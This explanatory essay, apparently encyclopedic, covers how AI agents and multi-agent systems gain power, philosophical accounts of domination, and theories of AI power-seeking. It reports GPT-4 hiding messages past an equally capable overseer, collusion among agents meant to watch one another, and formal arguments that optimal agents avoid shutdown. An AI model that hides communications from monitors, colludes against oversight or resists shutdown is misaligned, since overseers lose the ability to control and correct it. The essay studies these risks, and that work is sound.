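# Dominance and Control by AI Agents, and How Groups of Agents Can Be Kept Cooperative

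## What AI agents are and how they come to hold power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. People now leave agents to work for hours or days at a time, often in groups, which raises two worries. One agent could come to dominate the others, meaning that it could interfere with their choices at will and with impunity. Agents could also together take over decisions that people used to make. Either could arise in ordinary ways, because much of the power agents hold today comes from routine engineering choices about what an agent can access and which agent directs the others.

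### Inside a single agent

Most current agents have a large language model at their core, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write a plausible reply to whatever text it receives. On its own the model can only write. Engineers therefore wrap it in a second program, the harness, which feeds it information and carries out its decisions. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, built an agent that finds faults in audio recordings from car interiors, and their account of how it works comes down to a cycle:

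1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will receive in one call: the user's request, the engineers' standing instructions, a catalogue of tools, any documents, and notes from earlier steps.
2. The model reasons over that text and settles on an action, for instance running a script on one of the recordings.
3. The harness runs the script and adds the result to the context.
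4. The model works through the enlarged context and chooses again. The loop ends when it returns an answer instead of another action.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a shorter definition of agents: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude.

Between calls, the model retains nothing about the task except what the harness supplies again, and the context has a maximum size. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate store early on because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one), and the plan would otherwise be lost. Whoever assembles an agent's context therefore decides what the agent can know about its task, which matters a good deal when one agent writes another's context.

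An AI agent gets its power from the tools it can use. A model connected to a company's payment system has far more power than the same model connected only to a searchable archive, though it is no more intelligent. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. They also report that deployments rose sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous. Engineers can limit an agent's reach by running it in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the machine, as Hildenbrand and colleagues did with theirs.

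Agents can come to hold power without inventing their own purposes. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025) that no existing software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. But an agent still chooses how to pursue the goal its principal gives it, and on a long task most of the decisions are about how to proceed.

### Agents in groups

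A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that affect one another, whether they are run by one operator or many. In one common design, an orchestrator, or lead agent, splits up a task and assigns the parts to subagents. In Anthropic's research tool, the lead agent plans a search, creates subagents, and tells each what to look for and where its job ends. It then collects the results and decides whether to stop or create more subagents. With Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a fair part of the benefit of using several agents may come from the extra computation.

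On paper, the orchestrator has almost total power over its subagents. In *AOrchestra* (2026), it chooses the instructions, context, tools and underlying model that define each subagent. The orchestrator itself can only delegate or finish, and never acts on the outside environment directly. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), every agent writes to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads. The subagents that Hildenbrand and colleagues used never communicate with one another, and the orchestrator receives only their final message.

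Agents in these systems hold power because engineers built it into their roles, not because they seized it. The engineers did this for practical reasons, such as keeping each agent's context short. The power is also limited. Anthropic's lead agent controls the start and end of its subagents' work, but it has to wait for each batch to finish and cannot redirect the subagents midway.

Agents can also confer as peers. In a decentralised group, every agent can message every other and none has authority over the rest, so an agent's influence depends on whether others act on its messages. Researchers in an older field, autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, spent decades on the mechanisms such groups need. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare that work with today's language-model agents and find most of it missing. They list negotiation, reputation and voting as absent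 or unused, and norms, institutions and roles as not modelled. The older systems had formal message types that distinguished asking an agent for a fact it already held from asking it to go and ask someone else. Current agents mostly write to each other in ordinary prose and infer what was meant. The paper's claim about roles seems too sweeping, since Hildenbrand and colleagues assign every subagent a role and a restricted set of tools, but its claims about voting and negotiation are easier to accept.

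Other agents, such as two shops' pricing programs or two people's assistants competing for the same appointment, have different owners and meet in a market or on a network. They have no common orchestrator, and no single principal can switch them all off.

A mathematics project shows how many agents can now work together. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set groups of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that proved they can involved roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and that the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. The agents sent an average of eight or nine messages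 a second, far more than a team of people could follow as it happened.

People still made the large decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of the question to separate groups. When about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems, and they later used another AI tool to pool each group's most useful ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The project was cooperative, had a single principal, and produced a result that a computer could check, so conditions for human control were about as favourable as they could be.

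### Power taken and power given

An AI agent can hold power over other agents, as an orchestrator does over its subagents, or over people, as when a purchasing agent picks a firm's suppliers and the staff approve its choices without reading them. The two are connected, because a manager who delegates to an orchestrator also delegates, usually without thinking about it, to whatever the orchestrator delegates to.

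An AI agent can gain control over people by taking it or by being given it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, calls these "active" and "passive" loss of control. The loss is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and passive when people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as causes of passive loss of control. Competitive pressure makes it hard, for example, for a firm to keep setting prices at a weekly meeting when its rivals let agents set them every minute.

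Researchers have mostly studied the active route. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 relevant studies and rated the case "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. They covered models only up to mid-2025 and excluded passive loss of control, so the grade is no reassurance about power that people give away. As evidence for that route, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Leaving such errors uncorrected is a much smaller step than handing over an institution, but the mechanism does not require a very capable AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people can lose varying degrees of control through the behaviour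 of AI far below superintelligence.

### Why aligned agents can still fail together

Alignment is the usual remedy proposed for badly behaved AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines it as the problem of getting a single AI system to act in accordance with its principal's values and preferences. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean AI that does good. Under the narrow definition, an agent can be perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator, so a few people could use obedient agents to gain power over everyone else.

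Alignment also differs from control. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for the developer's control, since strong enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. That holds for one system and one developer. With several principals, the group can produce a result that none of them wanted even if every agent serves its own principal faithfully.

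Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose two diners, A and B, each have such an assistant. The numbers below are invented, and only their ranking matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B's assistant books one table | B's assistant books everywhere |
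|---|---|---|
| A's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A's assistant books everywhere | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by booking everywhere, whether B's assistant books one table (4 points against 3) or books everywhere (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both assistants book everywhere and each diner gets 2 points, although each could have had 3 if both assistants had booked one table. This is a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. Better alignment does not help, because each assistant is already doing the best it can for its own user, but changing the rules can. If a cancellation fee takes 2 points from anyone who books everywhere, that choice yields 2 instead of 4 when the other assistant books one table, and 0 instead of 2 when the other books everywhere. Booking one table is then the better move in both cases.

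### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict, and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is such a failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, as between firms that ought to compete.

Coordination failures can be mundane. When Anthropic's subagents were given a vague brief about the semiconductor shortage, one researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Hammond and colleagues tested a more dangerous case in a driving simulation. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs,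 compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. They created the conflict deliberately and used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so the results show that shared goals are not enough but are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

Dominance can arise from the way agents solve miscoordination, though not from miscoordination itself. Agents with identical goals can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the rest follow. Hammond and colleagues note that the leader then has no reason to lie. If the agents' goals differ, the leader may have a reason to lie, and the others may well keep following it out of habit.

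Conflict leads to dominance more directly. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some and worse for none. The definition covers both a war and two agents greedily booking restaurants. Many conflicts leave every agent worse off and none in control, as in the 2, 2 cell of the table. But one agent can gain by coercing another, for example by threatening to reveal private information or by hacking a rival to cut its resources. Unmanaged competition over a shared resource can also end with only "a small number of powerful actors" still able to use it. Experimenters have begun to test how language-model agents behave when they share a resource.

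In collusion, a coalition dominates at the expense of those outside it. In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting self-adjusting pricing software. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation that found adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Most likely, the programs learned to stop undercutting each other without being told to, and drivers paid more as a result.

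The same failure could make people lose control as well as money, because many schemes for supervising AI have one system watch another and depend on the two not cooperating. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers told GPT-4 to hide messages in innocent-looking text, and it got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The model was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it would do this unprompted. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating, but they don't predict the same for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. They also note that developers still tested their systems mostly one at a time.

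## What domination is, and how to tell who decides

A tax office, a restaurant critic and an orchestrator all have power over somebody, and most people object to only some of it. Political philosophers use the word domination for a kind of power that is objectionable even when its holder behaves well. Writers on AI usually take their definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who gave it in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996). On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

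1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other party. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it.
2. It can interfere at will and with impunity, so that whether it does so depends on its own wishes and costs it little.
3. The interference affects choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Domination doesn't require actual interference. Pettit's standard example, which goes back to the Roman republicans, is an enslaved person with a kindly master who never gives an order. Isaiah Berlin equates freedom with the absence of interference, so on his account the person is free as long as the master stays kind. Pettit objects that the person can do as they like only because the master keeps allowing it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, a later restatement, Pettit borrows Berlin's picture of freedom as a set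 of open doors and adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. The doorkeeper has "standby control" even if every door stays open. An employer who can legally fire people at will has the same kind of control, however indulgent the employer is.

The degree of domination depends on how heavy a penalty the stronger party can impose, how much trouble or danger it would face in doing so, and whether its advantage is temporary or lasting. An agent that can spend $50 of its user's money has less dominating power than one that can empty the account. Pettit offers a rougher test for a person's overall standing: people are free when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

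### Influence, authority and skill

A friend who recommends a film may influence what you do this evening without removing any of your other options. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference because they misrepresent the options, but an offer that someone can refuse only adds one. Influence and interference can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports Marilyn Friedman's objection that anyone with a gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings, and so would dominate them without ever trying. One reply is to count only what a person could do without risking a penalty. On this view, a persuasive person has much less power where the law punishes fraud.

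Legitimate authority interferes with people, often heavily. A tax office, for example, takes money from people who would prefer to keep it. Pettit argues that interference doesn't dominate people when they control it. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) summarises what this requires of an official's discretion. People must be able to contest the decision and punish abuse, and they must have good reason by local standards to trust the official. Citizens must also have equal influence over the underlying laws, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. When these conditions are met, someone who loses out has had "tough luck" but hasn't been dominated.

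Frank Lovett, another republican theorist (in the tradition of the Roman republic, not the American party), holds that power stops being arbitrary once effective and publicly known rules constrain it, whoever wrote them. He once accepted that even apartheid might cease to be domination if officials stuck strictly to published rules, though it would remain oppressive. Pettit's stricter version suits AI better, because the people who write an agent's rules are often not the people it affects.

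An agent can be more skilled than people without dominating them. A chess program that can beat everyone alive has no power over any of them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses David Estlund's phrase "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone who knows better has a right to rule. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a proprietary program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, but only with warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the score to inform a sentence but not determine it.

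Skill can still weaken the controls on whoever has it. When a central bank explains itself badly, other checks can remain, such as a legislature that can replace its leaders. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if overseers could no longer judge the work, since all of them depend on that judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people don't need to follow an expert's reasoning and need only check the expert's track record. Rost doubts that they could do even this with a vastly more capable system, which might shape the measures they would use.

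### Four cases

Suppose an assistant runs a firm's accounts and has always done everything its users ask, but nobody can revoke its access or switch it off. On Pettit's definition, it still dominates the firm, provided that it counts as acting at will, because the firm's money is safe only while the assistant stays obedient. Sparrow (2023) makes this argument about superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. A system that consulted people before every step would still dominate them if they could not check its power when they disagreed. Sparrow allows that people would keep their freedom if the system could not act against their interests, presumably because it was designed to be incapable of wanting to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong.

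Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning condemns God. A perfectly good and all-powerful being could also interfere in ways that nobody could control, so anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. This won't persuade readers who would not welcome God's existence. It also bears on how bad domination by a benevolent power would be, but does not refute the claim that such a power dominates. In practice, obeying and being stoppable are separate properties of present-day assistants, so even a thousand tests of obedience provide no evidence that anyone can stop the system. An assistant's reach also matters, because an unstoppable one that could only write text to one user would have little capacity to interfere with anything.

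An orchestrator doesn't dominate its operator if the operator has capped its spending, barred it from deleting files and kept the ability to halt it. The operator controls what it can do and can end the arrangement. Within those limits, the orchestrator still gives its subagents work, tools and information, or withholds them, as it sees fit. People outside the firm may have less control over an agent than its operator does. Sparks and Jayaram describe a bank that uses a program to decide on loans. If customers have no say in the program's rules and can't contest a refusal, the program carries out the bankers' will, however faithfully it follows those rules. So whether an agent's rules are reassuring depends partly on who set them.

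A recommendation that everyone follows is harder to classify. If every driver in a town obeys the same navigation app, the app determines where the traffic goes, but this is only large-scale influence, because each driver could ignore it without penalty. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms go beyond influence. Its first example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements will spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a program he has no control over.

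Hamilton's better evidence concerns news feeds. In research that Facebook facilitated, people's posts became more positive or negative depending on which kind of material researchers had put in their feeds. He grants that newer studies have eased some fears about these algorithms, but argues that the unaccountable power to shape what people see is objectionable anyway. He rejects the reply that users can leave, because they give up a great deal by doing so and still live under politicians whom everyone else's feeds helped elect.

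The feed is a stronger case than the navigation app because a company can bury a subject without users knowing anything is missing, which closes off their options or misrepresents those options. The engagement ring is a weak case. If every program that people have to work around dominates them, the word "domination" loses its moral seriousness, a difficulty philosophers call "cheap domination".

Obedient agents under one person's command raise no such doubts, because the commander dominates and the agents are the means. With such agents, the commander needs fewer people to cooperate. Critics of Pettit have long pointed out that some group could always gang up on any individual, which would seem to make domination inescapable. Lovett answers that such a group dominates only if it is a "latent team", meaning one that has already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together.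 A human tyrant has to keep such a team together, and clerks and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Perfectly obedient agents would be a latent team that never dissolved, which is one reason Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power.

### Whether only the probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference, and they think it can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) reports their argument that a person under someone else's power is less free because interference is more probable than it would otherwise be. The size of the increase is a question of fact and differs from master to master. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson hold a similar view, which they call probabilism. They argue that if a city forbids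 white houses, it is sensible to ask how likely the constable is to enforce the ban before worrying about it.

The two views can lead to very different judgments about an AI agent. Suppose two agents have full control of different users' bank accounts. One agent has a 10% chance of misusing the account within a year, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. On Carter and Kramer's view, the user with the safer agent is far freer. Pettit would say that both users depend on their agent's continued good conduct, and that neither is free in that respect until someone can take the agent's access away.

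Republicans reply that slavery by its nature makes a person unfree, however unlikely a particular master is to interfere. They add that the probability view seems to treat grovelling as a way to become freer. Someone who learns to flatter a violent partner makes an outburst less likely, but it would be strange to call that person freer. Carter and Kramer answer that the flatterer has lost the option of speaking plainly and being left in peace, and that their theory can count this loss. The grovelling objection therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The hard case for them is a master who would not interfere whatever the other person said or did.

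Goldwater thinks both sides are wrong to concede that a master can avoid interfering. On this view, owning someone is already interference, just as prison walls interfere with a prisoner who sits still all day. If that is right, the non-interference view can explain the case of the kindly master without appealing to probabilities.

Pettit's side has trouble with cases where someone can interfere with others but doesn't seem to dominate them. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. Most people would say he dominates only those children. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that defining domination as just the capacity to interfere makes it far too broad. A mugger has power over his victim for a few minutes, but society does not back him and the courts will punish him if they can. For Gädeke, domination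 depends on a social order that gives one side power over the other. An agent that stumbles on a leaked password is somewhat like the mugger, while an agent with permanent administrator's rights, in a firm where nobody may overrule it, is closer to the master.

Pettit's approach has a practical advantage for people who design or buy AI systems. An engineer can quickly list an agent's permissions, but estimating the probability of misuse requires predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Probability is still useful for deciding what to fix first, because most programs that can write to a disk could in principle wipe it, and it would not help to treat every one of them as a case of domination.

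### Whether software can act at will, and whether it can suffer domination

Pettit holds that only agents, meaning beings that act intentionally on beliefs and desires, can dominate. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that automating government decisions should reduce domination, because a program has no will or moods, so nobody has to win its favor through deference, and it applies the same rule to everyone. Even if the rule only expresses what some official wanted, people at least know in advance how it will apply to them.

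This works well for a red-light camera, one of their own examples, but badly for an agent built on a language model, which chooses its own route to a goal and so brings back the discretion that automation was supposed to remove. Whether such an agent has a will in any deeper sense is an open question, but the definition may apply either way. It seems enough that the agent selects among several actions, some of which would interfere with people, and that no enforced rule or human decision determines which one it takes.

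Someone who thinks domination requires real intentions can still say that people dominate others through software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that algorithms in some warehouses set workloads and cut the hours of staff who fall short, and that the staff usually cannot contest this. On the orthodox republican view, the employer dominates the staff through the program. That is convincing as long as the employer could change the program. It is less convincing for the German petrol stations' pricing software, if the programs did learn to stop undercutting one another without instructions from anyone. Other theorists, including Gädeke, allow that in such cases a system can dominate without any particular dominator.

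The definition can also apply to people's power over agents. If people can halt an agent at any time and for any reason, they have the kind of arbitrary discretion that republicans object to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) briefly acknowledges that if the agent were the kind of subject that non-domination protects, the argument for keeping a human veto would also be an argument against that veto. The paper does not pursue this point or the wider question of AI rights. Sparrow reaches a related conclusion, that there is "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own".

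Most of the difficulty disappears if one separates whether an agent dominates another from whether it wrongs that agent. Pettit's three conditions describe a structure of power, and an experimenter can check whether one agent is able to cut off another's resources at will. The conditions cannot establish whether this wrongs the second agent, which depends on whether it has interests or a standing that others ought to respect. A dominating agent also does not have to be the stronger one. Andreas Schmidt has pointed out that two equally matched gunslingers each have uncontrolled power over the other, and Lovett now accepts that such domination can be mutual. The same is true of two AI agents that can each delete the other's files.

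### Counting who can settle a decision

Domination is a relation between particular parties, so the concept is little help in understanding the navigation app, which controls no driver and yet determines the traffic. One can also ask who is able to settle a decision, which is easier to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions.

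Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

AI can reduce people's power to decide in at least three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options people get to choose from.

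In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can carry a motion. There are ten ways to choose those three, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If two AIs that always vote alike replace two of the people, the pair acts as one voter with two votes. The pair can win with any one of the three remaining people, and those three people can win without the pair. That makes four minimal coalitions, and each contains a human.

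If a third AI joins and always votes with the other two, the three AIs form a majority by themselves and the two remaining people can't affect any result. The three AIs are then the only minimal coalition. The table also includes a committee whose three AIs vote independently. Its last column counts how many of the possible splits among the other voters would let a given person's vote decide the outcome.

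| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Of these, with a human | Members in each | Splits in which one person's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 of 16 |
| Three people, two AIs that vote alike | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 of 8 |
| Two people, three AIs that vote alike | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Two people, three independent AIs | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 of 16 |

The minimal coalitions are always the same size, so tracking size alone would not reveal any change in power. The two committees with three AIs have the same number of people, but in one of them the people have no power, solely because the AIs vote alike. Three copies of one model, given the same information, could easily come close to doing so. Even with only two AIs, voting alike reduces the share of possible splits that a person's vote decides from three-eighths to a quarter, although a motion still needs at least one human's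 support to pass.

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee with three AIs that vote alike has reached this state for its own decisions. Three people who always voted together would produce the same count, so one has to look at the coalition's members to see whether AIs are in control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes the end state as one in which they are, and gives reasons why people might not get out of it: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Researchers call a slow shift toward this state gradual disempowerment.

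### When people keep every vote

Agenda control can leave all ten human coalitions in place. In another invented example, five people have money for one project, a clinic, a library or a road. An AI assistant studies the proposals and puts two of them to a vote. The members' preferences are as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Library | Road |
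| Two | Library | Road | Clinic |
| One | Road | Clinic | Library |

The clinic beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the clinic by three to two. Each project wins against one rival and loses to the other, so the assistant decides the outcome by choosing which two go to a vote. Every vote is free and honest, and every minimal coalition still consists of three people.

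Preferences often aren't circular like this. If one project would beat both of the others, the assistant could keep it from winning only by leaving it off the ballot, and members who knew about it might object. Boudreaux worries that they often wouldn't know. When an AI has searched a thousand possibilities and presented four, the people choosing can't see the ones it rejected. This matters even if the assistant has no ulterior motive, because any method of shortening a list favours some results over others.

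Moon and Boudreaux know that counting votes is not enough, and they recommend testing whether AI systems shape the alternatives people see. Such a test would need a record of what the AI left out and someone with the time and knowledge to review it.

Deference is just as hard to detect from a count of coalitions. Five people who approve every AI recommendation without reading it have the same ten minimal coalitions as five who argue over each one. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own, because it falls both when the AI improves and when people stop checking. An organisation could tell the two apart by planting known errors among the recommendations and seeing how many its staff catch. In June 2026 RAND was developing "agency audits"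 to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

The counts are also the same whether a committee orders lunch or air strikes, which is presumably why Moon and Boudreaux want minimum levels of human participation only where the stakes are high. A group can also be decisive without dominating. Every majority can outvote its minority, but whether it can do so with impunity depends on courts, elections and whoever can change the rules. If a company's board can dissolve the committee with three AIs at any time, the AIs decide the committee's business but don't dominate the board.

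Classifying members as human or AI can also mislead. If one person owns the three AIs and tells them how to vote, the AIs appear to control the committee, but that person controls every decision it makes.

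## Whether agents have reason to seek power

The three AIs in the committee example needed no ambition to end up in control, because somebody gave them the votes. Many researchers expect that capable agents would also go after power themselves, almost regardless of the goals people gave them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents pursue goals.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and options, and very hard to reach for an agent that someone has switched off.
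3. A capable agent will notice this.
4. Nothing else, such as the agent's other values or human controls, will hold it back.

An agent is power-seeking if it acquires resources, options or influence because they help with almost any goal. It doesn't have to be malicious or want power for its own sake. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay about superintelligence, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel.

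Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all want to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom added developing better technology to the list and called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If this is true, a very intelligent agent won't necessarily have decent values, which is a large part of the case for the fourth step.

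Joe Carlsmith developed the idea into a longer argument in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period to 2070: (1) powerful agents will become feasible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) they will end up taking power from humanity as a whole; and (6) this will be a catastrophe. Claims 2 and 3 are Carlsmith's explanation of why anyone would release an unrestrained agent.

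### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the second step in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

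Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path ends in room A, which the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a junction with three more rooms, B, C and D, and the agent can settle permanently in any one of them. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four rooms lie past the junction, so an agent that cares about the long run will go right three times in four, even though it was given no preference for junctions.

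Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of the power that a state *s* gives an agent is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and the average runs over the reward functions it might have. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, room A has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

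The theorem does not require the independent draws behind the three-in-four figure. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the 9 lands in room A in only 6 of them. In general, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. The result also depends on the agent's patience, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would compare room A with the junction itself, and would be as likely to go left as right.

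Shutdown is like room A because an agent that is off can reach no other state. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown if it could. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If one keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the scoring with arbitrary rewards, it is still usually best not to die straight away, because dying rules out the thousands of other outcomes a living player can reach.

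Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. In one of the paper's examples, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense is a conjecture, and they said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

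### When one agent's gain is another's loss

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021), an Alignment Forum post written under Turner's mentorship, defines a player's power as the highest reward it could expect if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' combined power is never less than that total, and equals it if and only if every player is making the best possible response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, rewards always add up to 0. If both players always choose rock, each could win by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1 and their combined power is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect better than 0 whatever they do,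 so their combined power is 0. As players get better, they leave each other fewer openings. Once there are none left, one player can gain power only if another loses it.

One commenter on the post thought this was obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for the others. Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected combined power to be constant however well people played.

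The larger difficulty is that few real situations are constant-sum. In the restaurant example, the two diners' assistants could get a total of 6 points or 4, depending on what they did. Stavrianos suspected that power isn't scarce in the same way among players with identical goals, but did not prove it. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats constant-sum games and games with identical goals as the ends of a scale, on which power becomes scarcer as goals conflict more. If that is right, how much people would lose when agents gained power depends on how much the agents' goals conflict with theirs, and the mathematics can't determine the degree of conflict.

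### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Few people dispute the first step for today's agents, since developers build them to pursue goals. But Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* why an intelligent system would have to want anything, and suggests that an agent trained for one task would be more likely to want to do that task than something random. Gallow then sets both doubts aside and tests the second step.

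Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, yet few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources on the way. Some people reply that acquiring power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which nobody has according to the orthogonality thesis.

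To make this precise, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the fork, because room A is as likely to be better than room B as to be worse, and the agent goes right more often only because more of the rooms are on the right.

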